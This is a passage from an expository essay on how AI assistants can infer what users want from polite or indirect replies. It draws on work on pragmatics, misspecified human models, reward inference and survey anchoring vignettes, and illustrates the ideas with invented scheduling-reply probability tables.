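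Machino and colleagues conclude that meaning and conversational habits both differ. The table partly supports this, because letting the three conversational parameters vary as well as all the meanings lowers the log loss by another 25 points. Another piece of their evidence is weaker. In the published conference paper, they report that forcing the countries to share one cost parameter raised the log loss from 11194 to 11222, and that sharing the weight on informing raised it to 11234. (The text prints the starting figure as 1994, but the table has 11194.) In both tests, they kept all the other parameters at their old values. The "all meanings" model shares both of these parameters and the social weight, yet after refitting it reaches 11219, which is lower than either result. Much of the increase in the two tests therefore came from not refitting the model.

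### What the missing effect of politeness shows

Letting the social weight differ between the countries did not improve the fit, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference in that weight. The social term contributed almost nothing to the fit in either country, and removing it raised the log loss by two points at most. The results therefore don't show that Britons and Americans care equally about politeness, or that a builder can leave the social weight out.

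Machino and colleagues suggest that their politeness ratings may have been a poor measure of what the speaker was trying to achieve. The ratings may also have picked up sarcasm and exaggeration (for example, in "extremely exhausted"), and the model can't represent either. The researchers also assumed that everyone in a country follows the same norms, which could have averaged out real differences between regions and classes. Differences between relationships raise a similar problem, because the model used one social weight per country for scenes between friends and scenes between people of different rank.

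The result for "very" shows how a model can attribute a difference between speakers to the wrong cause. The national gap for "very" closed in the second experiment, which removed the conversation. This suggests that the word's literal meaning is similar in both countries. Yet letting only the meaning of "very" vary improved the model of the dialogue data by 23 points, nearly as much as the 24 points gained by varying "quite". Because the thresholds could vary, they may have accounted for a difference that came from conversational habits. An assistant with such a model might interpret "very" correctly in conversation but misread it in a report, where the speaker isn't thanking anyone.

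Dividing speakers into two countries is coarse, even for meanings. Machino and colleagues recommend a hierarchical model, which estimates individual and group habits together, like the one in *From partners to populations* (2021).

### A reply table for two speakers

A builder can also skip the separate parts and write down how often each speaker gives each reply. In the scheduling example, the person can answer "yes", "it might be difficult" or "no", and she is either willing to move the meeting or unwilling. These probabilities are invented:

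| Speaker | What she wants | "Yes" | "It might be difficult" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Willing | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Direct | Unwilling | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Indirect | Willing | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Indirect | Unwilling | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The direct speaker mentions a difficulty equally often whether or not she wants to move the meeting. The indirect speaker occasionally says a plain "no" and sometimes agrees to a move she doesn't want.

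Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that the person is willing, and hears "it might be difficult". If it knows that she is indirect, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or 0.94, that she is unwilling. If it doesn't know her convention, it first averages the two speakers' reply probabilities, giving each speaker the weight it thinks she deserves:

| What the assistant believes about the speaker | P("difficult" if willing) | P("difficult" if unwilling) | P(unwilling, given "difficult") |
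|---|---|---|---|
| She is direct | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| She is indirect | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Either is equally likely | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| She is indirect with probability 0.1 | 0.185 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

When the assistant hears the same four words, the probability that the speaker is refusing is 0.50 for a direct speaker and 0.94 for an indirect one. If the two conventions are equally likely beforehand, the overall probability is 0.80. This is higher than the average of 0.72 because indirect speakers use the phrase about twice as often overall, so hearing it makes it more likely that the speaker is indirect.

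The table doesn't show why the indirect speaker talks this way. The phrase may simply mean "no" to her, she may care about the assistant's feelings, or she may feel that she can't say "no". All three explanations could produce the same numbers, but they predict different things about a phrase that isn't in the table, such as "that could be tricky". If she is trying to be kind, she will probably use the new phrase to refuse too, but if she has only learned that one particular phrase means "no", the assistant can't assume anything about the new one.

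The assistant needs more data when the builder lets more of the table vary between speakers. A new table for each speaker requires estimating four numbers, two for each preference, since each row must add up to one. Estimating just the 0.80 for indirect refusals to within about 0.1 would take around 60 replies from occasions when the assistant already knew that the speaker was unwilling. If the builder fixes both tables in advance, the assistant has to learn only one number about each user, the probability that she is indirect. It can learn this number much faster, but it will misread anyone whose habits match neither table.

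## Working out the damage when the assumed convention is wrong

An assistant with the wrong speaker model can reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. The assistant's misjudgments, and the traces they leave in its logs, depend on which term of the model is wrong.

### Praise, refusals and things left unsaid

Suppose the assistant drafts reports for the kind reviewer, whose social weight is 3, but its model of her has a social weight of 0. When she calls a draft "good", it puts the probability that the draft is good at 0.90, when the correct figure is 0.64. If half its drafts are bad, she will still praise 77 percent of all its drafts. In the logs, the error shows up as praise that doesn't predict use, as when she writes "good, thanks" and then rewrites the draft or never sends it. Her praise still carries some information, because good drafts get it more often than bad ones.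 An assistant that compared two ways of writing by how often she praised each would eventually pick the better one, though it would overestimate both.

Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues (2011) argue in *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings* that this kind of confusion can be useful when little is at stake but dangerous in, say, a cockpit emergency or a discussion of medical treatment. They add that high-stakes situations are especially likely to produce it, so a builder can't assume that people will stop being polite when the stakes are high.

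The indirect speaker in the reply table says "yes" to 15 percent of the moves she doesn't want, but an assistant that thinks she is direct assumes she never does this. If she is willing half the time, about 3 in every 22 of her acceptances are really refusals. They show up in the logs as repeated acceptances followed by cancellations. Meetings get cancelled for other reasons too, so the useful comparison is between her cancellation rate for meetings she agreed to move and her rate for meetings she scheduled herself.

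When she says "it might be difficult", the assistant looks for a room because it assumes she uses the phrase to refuse 20% of the time, when the actual figure is 80%. (In the choice formula, the mistake is in the grounding.) This mistake typically shows up in the conversation as a series of obstacles. The assistant solves one, she names another, and eventually she stops answering.

Brief instructions fail in a different way. Abbaschian imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to prepare a letter to the defence ministry. The leader doesn't say whether the letter should prepare an action or order it, because the answer seems obvious to the leader. The assistant picks the more drastic reading, and the ministry's AI system takes the letter for an order. The minister then takes the lack of hedging in that system's summary for urgency, and nothing along the way prompts anyone to ask what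 the leader meant.

In that case the assistant has the wrong context, which appears in both factors of Bayes' rule, so it misjudges both what the speaker is likely to want and what the speaker thinks can go without saying. The same mistake happens when a user writes "book the usual room" and the assistant books the one her department uses most instead of the one she means. She will then correct the same detail again and again, and her instructions will probably get longer as she learns what she has to spell out.

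### Four pairings of speaker and assistant

The reply table shows how much a wrong assumption costs. Suppose the person is willing to move the meeting half the time. The assistant hears one reply, guesses whichever answer its model makes more probable, and tosses a coin if they are equal. It guesses right this often:

| | Assistant assumes she is direct | Assistant assumes she is indirect |
|---|---|---|
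| She is direct | 90% | 90% |
| She is indirect | 71% | 90% |

The 71 percent is an average of two very different accuracy rates. When the indirect speaker is willing, the assistant that treats her as direct is right 97.5 percent of the time. When she is unwilling, it is right only 45 percent of the time, because it takes every polite "yes" as willingness and guesses at random whenever she says "it might be difficult".

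Mistaking a direct speaker for an indirect one doesn't reduce accuracy, but it changes the errors. An assistant that reads her correctly gives up on 10 percent of the moves she wants and pursues 10 percent of the moves she doesn't. An assistant that assumes she is indirect gives up on 20 percent of the moves she wants and never pursues an unwanted one. Which is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. The mistaken assistant is also overconfident. After she says "it might be difficult," it assigns a probability of 0.94 to a refusal, when the correct probability is 0.50.

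This asymmetry comes from the invented numbers. If the assistant that assumes directness broke ties by dropping the plan, it would be right 90 percent of the time with the indirect speaker too. If it broke them by always pressing on, it would be right 52.5 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the direct speaker always says "no" when she is unwilling, and mentions a difficulty 80 percent of the time when she is willing, because she wants help with it. An assistant that knows this is always right about her, while one that thinks she is indirect is right 60 percent of the time. Misreading her now lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points, slightly more than the 37.5 points lost by reading the indirect speaker as this kind of direct speaker.

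Even at 71 percent, the assistant guesses better than a coin flip, but its probabilities can score worse than if it had ignored her replies. Log loss penalises an assistant more heavily the less probability it gave to the truth. After a polite "yes", the assistant that assumes directness gives the truth zero probability, so one such reply makes its loss infinite. Staying at 0.5 throughout would have given it a modest loss.

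Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same pattern in simulations of people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness. A robot that treated the biases as random noise sometimes did worse than one that never updated its prior. But a robot that assumed the right kind of bias in the wrong amount usually did much better than one that assumed noise. The reply table behaves similarly. If the assistant knows that a speaker is indirect but thinks she uses "it might be difficult" in 60 percent of her refusals instead of 80, it puts the probability that the phrase is a refusal at 0.92 instead of 0.94.

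### Literal people and teaching people

If a builder has to assume a convention, one might be safer than the others. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this question for people who demonstrate a task to a robot. A literal person does the task well, while a pedagogic person chooses demonstrations that will inform the robot. In their example, the robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, and a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic therefore concludes that grass is forbidden when it sees them on the pavement. If the person was literal, the probability that grass is forbidden is only two-thirds.

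Call the literal person H₀ and the robot that expects her R₀, and call the pedagogic person H₁ and the robot that expects her R₁. U is the payoff that person and robot share, such as how accurately the robot infers the reward. Milli and Dragan proved that in any game with a shared payoff:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁. The second holds because H₁ adapted her behaviour to R₀, and the theory assumes that this does no worse than H₀'s behaviour. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. So interpreting a teacher literally never does worse than interpreting a literal person as a teacher.

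They then tested the robots on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person steered through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points per crossing, and the robot had to infer from the route which of the eight possible combinations was in use. One group earned points only for their own route, while the other knew that a learner would see the route and that they would also earn the learner's points.

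The literal robot did better with both groups, although the difference was not statistically significant among the people who were trying to teach. Part of the reason seems to be that the pedagogic model fit only 70 percent of these teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten points to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still ahead in that simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in unidentified ways.

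A more accurate model of the teachers didn't help either. Milli and Dragan gave the robot a blend of the two models that predicted the teachers' steps far better, and its guesses did not improve. Their explanation is that predicting behaviour and inferring its cause are different tasks. We can restate their small example with replies to nine proposals:

| What she wants | "Yes" | "It might be difficult" | "No" |
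|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unwilling | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B is the same except that its unwilling speaker says "it might be difficult" two-thirds of the time and "no" one-third, so it predicts her replies less well. Starting from even odds, A gives a refusal a probability of 1/2 after "it might be difficult", and B gives it 2/3. Two of the three were in fact refusals, so B infers her wishes better, assigning them a joint probability of 0.148 against A's 0.125. (The published proof gives B an extra factor of 2/3, a slip that would reverse the result.)

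B does better only because its error offsets a second error, the even starting odds. The person was unwilling six times out of nine, so the starting odds should be two to one that they are unwilling, and with those odds A does better. Improving one part of a model can therefore make the whole worse, so builders should score the assistant's conclusions about what people want as well as its predictions of what they will say.

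### Why the literal reading isn't always safer

For the scheduling assistant, the indirect reading is safer when the assumed convention is wrong. Reading the direct speaker as indirect gives 90 percent, while reading the indirect speaker as direct gives 71. Treating the direct reading as the literal one and applying Milli and Dragan's result would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the direct reading is safer.

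The theorem is correct, but its second step doesn't apply here. The pedagogic person chose her behaviour to suit a literal robot, so the literal robot understands her at least as well as it understands a literal person. The indirect speaker chose "it might be difficult" for listeners who share her habit, and that choice doesn't help a listener who expects directness. The first and third steps still hold, because each speaker does at least as well with an assistant that knows her convention, but without the second step they don't establish which of the two mistakes is worse.

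Both speakers are also pragmatic, in that each expects the listener to reason about why she chose her words. A direct speaker who says "it might be difficult" expects the listener to infer that the plan is still alive, since she would otherwise have said "no". Even taking her at her word therefore requires a guess about her convention. In Lewis's terms, the two speakers' conventions are two equilibria of a coordination problem. Milli and Dragan instead compared successive levels of reasoning that start from the same literal behaviour.

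Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated speakers and listeners in an RSA model. The listener used a description of one or two words to pick one of five pictures of coloured shapes. One speaker chose her words for a literal listener. The other expected the listener to reason about what else she could have said, so she said less.

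| | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker who expects a literal listener | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Speaker who expects a pragmatic listener | 80.5% | 81.2% |

The literal listener did worse with the more sophisticated speaker, because that speaker did not choose its words for a literal listener. The pragmatic listener did no worse with the plainer speaker. Both listeners had also learned the words imperfectly, so the plainer speaker's extra words helped them. These were programs with a vocabulary of eleven words, but they show that a listener can read too much into a plain speaker's words without doing worse.

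### When a speaker can't say "no"

The assistant also has to know which replies a person could have given. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will wrongly infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

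Suppose a speaker feels unable to say "no" to a proposal for Friday and can only answer "yes" or "it might be difficult". We can calculate how often she gives each answer with the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues. She values the day she wants at 1 and the other day at 0. "Yes" means Friday, while "it might be difficult" leaves both days equally likely and so is worth 0.5. At β = 2, she says "it might be difficult" 73 percent of the time when she is unwilling and 27 percent of the time when she is willing. If an assistant knows her options and starts from even odds, it should assign a probability of 0.73 to a refusal when it hears that answer.

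If the assistant thinks she could also have said "no", it expects "it might be difficult" 24 percent of the time whether or not she means no, so hearing the phrase doesn't change its estimate, which stays at 0.50. In effect, it reasons that she would have said "no" if she had meant it. This inference is sound for the direct speaker but wrong for someone who never had that option.

Freedman and colleagues simulated different mistakes of this kind on four grids with lava, using 24 pairs of option sets for each type of mistake. They measured the damage as regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than it would have if it had known the person's real options. The best option is the one with the highest reward by the person's own standards.

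| Best option | Options the robot assumes | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the person | Too few | 0.04 |
| Open to the person | Too many | −0.04 |
| Open to the person | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | Too many | 0.228 |
| Only in the robot's set | Some missing, some added | 2.059 |

The first two rows mirror each other because exchanging the real and assumed sets turns one mistake into the other. The speaker who can't say "no" belongs in the fourth row when she is unwilling. The fifth row is nearly ten times worse on average, but most of that comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake.

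Those disasters happen when the person's best available action is the worst of the actions the robot assumes she had. Suppose her manager is reading the thread, and she can say only "of course" or "whenever suits everyone". The second might land the meeting on a Saturday, which she values at −1 whatever she thinks of Friday. She will usually say "of course" even if she doesn't want the move, so the reply should raise the probability that she is willing only from 0.50 to 0.53. An assistant that assumes her options were "of course", "it might be difficult" and "no" raises it to 0.88, even though she may be unwilling, in which case her reply has moved the assistant away from the truth.

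Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options, because this makes the fifth kind of mistake less likely. The advice is reasonable, but a designer who follows it would still assume that a speaker who can't say "no" could have said it. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of their option sets at random, whereas real speakers probably leave out the same replies repeatedly. If a speaker rarely says "no", an assistant could keep the word in her set of options but treat it as hard for her to say.

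### How small an error is small enough

No speaker model will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in what the system infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that for robots learning from demonstrations, they do in some cases and not in others. When the possible actions form a continuous range, it is always possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. The construction is artificial because it changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions the robot happened to observe.

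The expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the error in the model of the person if the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, also curves downwards everywhere. Here c measures how strongly it curves, and the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the person's and grows as they differ more. In a test with ten people landing a simulated spacecraft, the inferred reward improved steadily as the researchers moved the model closer to how these people flew.

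Some ordinary feedback breaks the condition. Suppose a user says nothing when the work is good, complains when it is mediocre, and gives up and says nothing when it is hopeless. Her probability of silence falls and then rises as quality improves, but a curve that bends downwards everywhere can't fall and then rise. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover her feedback, and a slightly wrong model of her silence could still lead to a large error about her opinion.

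### Why more replies don't correct the mistake

More feedback may not correct an assistant whose model leaves out the true explanation for that feedback. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, studied Bayesian models with this flaw. They showed that, under fairly general conditions, more data concentrates the model's probability around whichever available explanation is closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

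Suppose an indirect speaker never wants meetings on Fridays, and the assistant tries to learn this from her replies to 20 proposals. It assumes she is direct, but allows a 1 percent chance that she says "yes" or "no" by mistake:

| | "Yes" | "It might be difficult" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's model if she likes Fridays | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Assistant's model if she doesn't | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
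| Her real habit when unwilling | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

On average, her 20 replies will be "yes" three times, "it might be difficult" sixteen times and "no" once. The sixteen have no effect, because the assistant expects that phrase equally often whether or not she likes Friday meetings. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that she likes them by 79, and the "no" divides the odds by 79. Together, the replies take the assistant from even odds to 6,241 to 1 that she likes Friday meetings. After 40 replies in the same proportions, the odds are about 39 million to 1.

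Neither of the assistant's explanations is close to her real habit, but "she likes Fridays" is closer (a divergence of 0.94 against 1.38), because she politely says "yes" more often than she says "no". An assistant with the indirect table would have reached the right answer from the same replies. The first assistant's estimates of its own uncertainty are also unreliable. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that when the model is wrong, a range meant to contain the right value 95 percent of the time can contain it far less often.

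A wrong assumption does this kind of harm only when it changes which preference best explains the replies. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a model can recover the right curve through noisy data even if it assumes the wrong shape for the noise. Likewise, if a direct speaker says the wrong word 10 percent of the time and the assistant expects 1 percent, it will be too confident early on but will still learn what she wants.

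Counting how often "it might be difficult" appears in the logs can reveal that both of the assistant's explanations fit badly. The final odds from Bayes' rule can't reveal this, because they only compare the explanations with each other. Either explanation predicts about four uses of the phrase in 20 replies, and a speaker who matched either one would use it sixteen or more times in only about one in 70 million sets of 20 replies. A builder who checks for such mismatches will learn that the assumed convention is wrong, but the count alone doesn't establish what the speaker means by the phrase.

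## Separating a speaker's convention from the speaker's preference

Finding the right convention is harder than noticing a wrong one, because the assistant sees only the replies, and every reply depends on both the speaker's convention and her preference.

### Two explanations for the same replies

Many systems record only whether a user accepted a proposal. Suppose the scheduling assistant does this, and let q be the share of its proposals that the person really wants. The reply table gives these yes-rates for the two speakers:

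Direct: 0.80 × q

Indirect: 0.95 × q + 0.15 × (1 − q) = 0.15 + 0.80 × q

If the person accepts 55 percent of proposals, she may be a direct speaker who wants 69 percent of them or an indirect speaker who wants 50 percent. Observing her responses to ten thousand more proposals would make the 55 percent figure more precise but would not show which explanation is correct. The same ambiguity arises at any acceptance rate between 15 and 80 percent, and the two estimates of the share she wants always differ by about 19 percentage points. A builder could choose between them by assuming that people usually want about half of what an assistant proposes, but the choice would then rest entirely on that assumption.

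Keeping the wording helps a great deal:

| | "Yes" | "It might be difficult" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct speaker who wants 69% of proposals | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| Indirect speaker who wants 50% of proposals | 55% | 42.5% | 2.5% |

If the record includes all three replies, the two conventions can produce the same frequencies in only one case. In that case, a direct speaker who wants 98.75 percent of proposals and an indirect speaker who wants 80 percent both say "yes" 79 percent of the time, mention a difficulty 20 percent of the time, and say "no" 1 percent of the time.

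This works only because the assistant already has both tables. If it had to learn a new speaker's table from the same replies, it would have to estimate five unknowns (q and four reply probabilities) from only two independent frequencies. Very different combinations of habits and wishes would fit the replies equally well.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The person's policy π is what she would do in each possible situation, so p(R) = π. When the behaviour consists of replies, the planner includes the speaker's convention.

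"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. So even an observer who knew what a person would say to every proposal could not rule out any reward function.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. For example, the person may want nothing and just happen to behave this way, or she may want only to behave exactly as she does. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image, with both the reward and the planner reversed.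 In the mirror image for our indirect speaker, she wants the meetings she turns down and reliably chooses the reply that prevents them.

Their poker example is less strange. Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same move in both cases, even though her motives are opposite.

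Nobody has the absurd planners in the proof, but the practical problem also arises with ordinary speakers, such as the two whose yes-rates are given above.

Critics also object that the sensible explanation might still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd explanations are short, but they only conjectured that the sensible one is much longer. They argue that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating reward from planner. Critics reply that the behaviour is intricate too, and that similar reasoning would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the state in which the universe began. This is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but it is weaker against the mirror image, which is never more than a few symbols longer than the original.

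A third objection is that people work out each other's wishes every day. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what is reasonable to want and do that don't come from observation alone. But they cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The shared assumptions may therefore be least reliable between people with different conventions, which is where an assistant most needs them.

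A system that only has to predict whether the user will click "accept" doesn't need to separate her convention from her preference, and can use any explanation that fits. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, holds that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, which is a different purpose from predicting them. The assistant has to satisfy the user, so it needs to know whether she wanted the 55 percent of meetings she accepted.

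### Assumptions that get around the result

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for the weakest extra assumptions that would let a system learn the planner along with the reward. They began by assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. For the assistant, this means a speaker uses the same convention for all similar proposals. This assumption doesn't rule out the mirror image, because a person can consistently act against their own preferences.

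They then considered two additional assumptions. The first is that the person is close to optimal, which in our case means she says "yes" more often to things she wants than to things she doesn't. This rules out the mirror image but doesn't separate the direct speaker from the indirect one, since both satisfy it. The second is that the system is given the person's reward on some of the tasks. The system learns how she plans from those tasks, then uses this to infer her reward on the rest. For the assistant, the equivalent tasks are anchor items, which are proposals for which it already has her preference.

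In the experiments, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that stood in for the planner was so inaccurate that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning, even when some rewards were known. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between flexible learning and relying on known human biases. Fixing the two reply tables in advance is one such compromise.

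Their assumption of consistency is strong, as they admit, because people may have different biases in different kinds of task. Speakers also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning, and points out that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes treats their behaviour as fixed. A new user is still learning for the first few weeks, while she finds out which phrases the assistant understands.

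Watching a person in more varied situations solves a different problem, which is making a learned reward carry over to new environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that this works when the observed environments differ enough, even if the data don't identify the reward completely. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that variety removes ambiguity only if the person acts optimally, and that it may not help when how she chooses is also unknown.

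Once the system knows how a person chooses, even an unreasonable habit can be informative. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a rational walker avoids a hole regardless of which of two prizes is larger, while an overoptimistic walker risks the hole to reach the larger prize, showing the observer which prize is larger.

### What survey researchers do about it

Survey researchers face the same confusion when people use the same rating scale in different ways. A response style is a habit of answering that has little to do with the question, such as agreeing with most statements or avoiding the ends of the scale. Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson (1995) found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than Canadian and American students, and that the Americans used the extremes most. These differences were generally small and didn't change how the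 groups' average answers compared.

The indirect speaker's false acceptances are a response style that survey researchers call acquiescence and often deal with by asking the question in opposite forms. The assistant could ask "Shall I move it to Friday?" about some meetings, chosen at random, and "Shall I keep it on Thursday?" about the others. Suppose she wants to move a share q of the meetings and keep the rest. If she is direct, her yes-rates for the two questions are 0.80q and 0.80(1 − q), which add up to 0.80 whatever q is. If she is indirect, they add up to 1.10. The assistant can therefore identify her convention from the sum, even if it records only "yes" or "not yes".

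The method works because the assistant knows she dislikes one of the two options, even though it doesn't know which. It works only if she has a view about every meeting and finds both questions equally awkward to say no to.

*What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) describes another weakness of rating scales, the reference-group effect. People rate themselves by comparison with those around them, so the same answer can mean different things in different places. Experts on East Asia and North America agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic, but questionnaires didn't show this. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed whom participants compared themselves with. Differences were also larger between people from different cultural backgrounds living in one country than between people from different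 countries, presumably because those living in one country had more similar comparison groups.

The mismatch between experts and questionnaires is weak evidence by itself, because some psychologists deny that the Japanese are more collectivistic than Americans. If they are right, the questionnaires may have been accurate and the experts mistaken. The manipulation is better evidence, because it changed the comparison while the people stayed the same. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* tests the effect on two large international surveys but still describes it as under-examined. Similarly, a user who tells an assistant that a draft is "good" may be comparing it with an intern's work or with her own.

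Gary King, Christopher Murray, Joshua Salomon and Ajay Tandon introduced a more direct remedy, anchoring vignettes, in 2004. Respondents rate their own situation, then use the same scale to rate short descriptions of invented people. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in those ratings show how each respondent uses the scale. In the raw answers, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico, but the order reversed when the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's vignette ratings.

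Suppose two users each give an assistant's report 4 out of 5. Both also rate a sample report that contains three wrong dates. The first user gives the sample a 2, and the second gives it a 4. The second user's rating of the assistant's report therefore doesn't show that she thought it was any better than the faulty one.

The method rests on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for themselves and for the vignettes. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of whatever the survey measures, apart from random differences. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) presents ways to evaluate and choose vignettes. Other researchers have tested the assumptions, mostly on questions about health.

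The results are discouraging for vignette equivalence. *Slipping anchor?* tested whether different kinds of people see the same distance between two vignettes, and found that they did not in data on the health of older people in England. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, found encouraging support for response consistency in some of the most widely used health vignettes, but countries and social groups differed substantially in how healthy they rated the fictional people.

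Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues tested whether people rate themselves and others on the same scale in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*. Members of an internet panel described and rated their own health, then in a later interview rated vignettes that were in fact their own descriptions. If they used the scale consistently, the two ratings should not differ systematically. Developers could adapt this test by having an assistant describe a user's own past meeting as somebody else's and ask the user how well it was handled.

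### Testing with proposals she doesn't want

For the scheduling assistant, the most useful anchor items are proposals that it knows the person doesn't want, because the two speakers turn them down differently. If the assistant records only "yes" or "not yes", it has to wait for a false "yes" to identify an indirect speaker. An indirect speaker says "yes" to 15 percent of unwanted proposals, while a direct speaker never does. The chance that an indirect speaker gives no false "yes" in n anchors is 0.85ⁿ, so the assistant needs 19 anchors to have at least a 95 percent chance of identifying her.

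It learns much faster if it keeps the wording. By Bayes' rule, each reply multiplies the odds that she is indirect by how often an indirect speaker would give it, divided by how often a direct speaker would:

| Reply to an unwanted proposal | Direct | Indirect | Effect on the odds that she is indirect | Effect if 1 anchor in 20 is really wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0 | 0.15 | Certain | × 4.75 |
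| "It might be difficult" | 0.20 | 0.80 | × 4 | × 3.8 |
| "No" | 0.80 | 0.05 | ÷ 16 | ÷ 16 |

If the odds start even, two mentions of a difficulty make them 16 to 1 that she is indirect. If the assistant uses two anchors and then picks the more likely convention, it will correctly identify 92 percent of indirect speakers and 96 percent of direct ones.

The last column shows what happens when the assistant is sometimes wrong about what she wants, which is a failure of vignette equivalence. Suppose it uses a 7 a.m. meeting as an anchor, assuming she would dislike it, but she is an early riser and likes the idea. If she is direct and says "yes", an assistant that trusts its anchors completely will become certain that she is indirect. Allowing for 1 bad anchor in 20 makes the "yes" moderate evidence instead of proof, and barely changes the weight of the other two replies.

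Response consistency can fail too. If an assistant proposes a meeting at 3 a.m., it can be sure the speaker doesn't want it, but the proposal is so absurd that even an indirect speaker may feel free to say "no". Better anchors look like ordinary proposals. The assistant may already have some in its logs, such as a time it suggested before it learned that the speaker picks up her son then. Using old replies also spares her from turning down proposals made only to test her.

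*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) applied anchors to language models that grade other models' answers from 1 to 5. The anchors were answers to benchmark questions, already known to be correct or incorrect. Judges that didn't see the answer key gave correct answers 3.91 on average and incorrect ones 2.32. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, which more than doubled the gap. The main analysis used the ratings made with the key to define the scale, but the judges rated the experimental answers without the key. This gives clearer anchors but again assumes response consistency, here meaning that a judge uses the scale in the same way with and without the key.

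### Other feedback, later behaviour and private questions

An assistant without anchors may still have several kinds of feedback from one person, such as her reply, a thumbs-up button and whether she adds the event to her own calendar. Suppose each is either favourable or unfavourable. With one kind, the assistant has a single frequency from which to estimate three unknowns: q, how often the reaction is favourable when she wants the proposal, and how often it is favourable when she doesn't. With three kinds, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, because the reactions can combine in eight ways. Usually only two solutions then fit, and they differ only in which proposals count as wanted and which as unwanted. The assumption that she reacts more favourably to what she wants rules one of them out.

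This requires the reactions to be independent once we know whether she wants the proposal. Interaction-grounded learning, a method for learning from feedback whose meaning the system doesn't know in advance, makes a related assumption. Politeness can easily make the reactions dependent. A person who says "yes" to be kind may click the thumbs-up for the same reason, and the assistant will then mistake one act of politeness for two signs of approval. The assistant should therefore look for feedback that she doesn't think of as a message to anyone.

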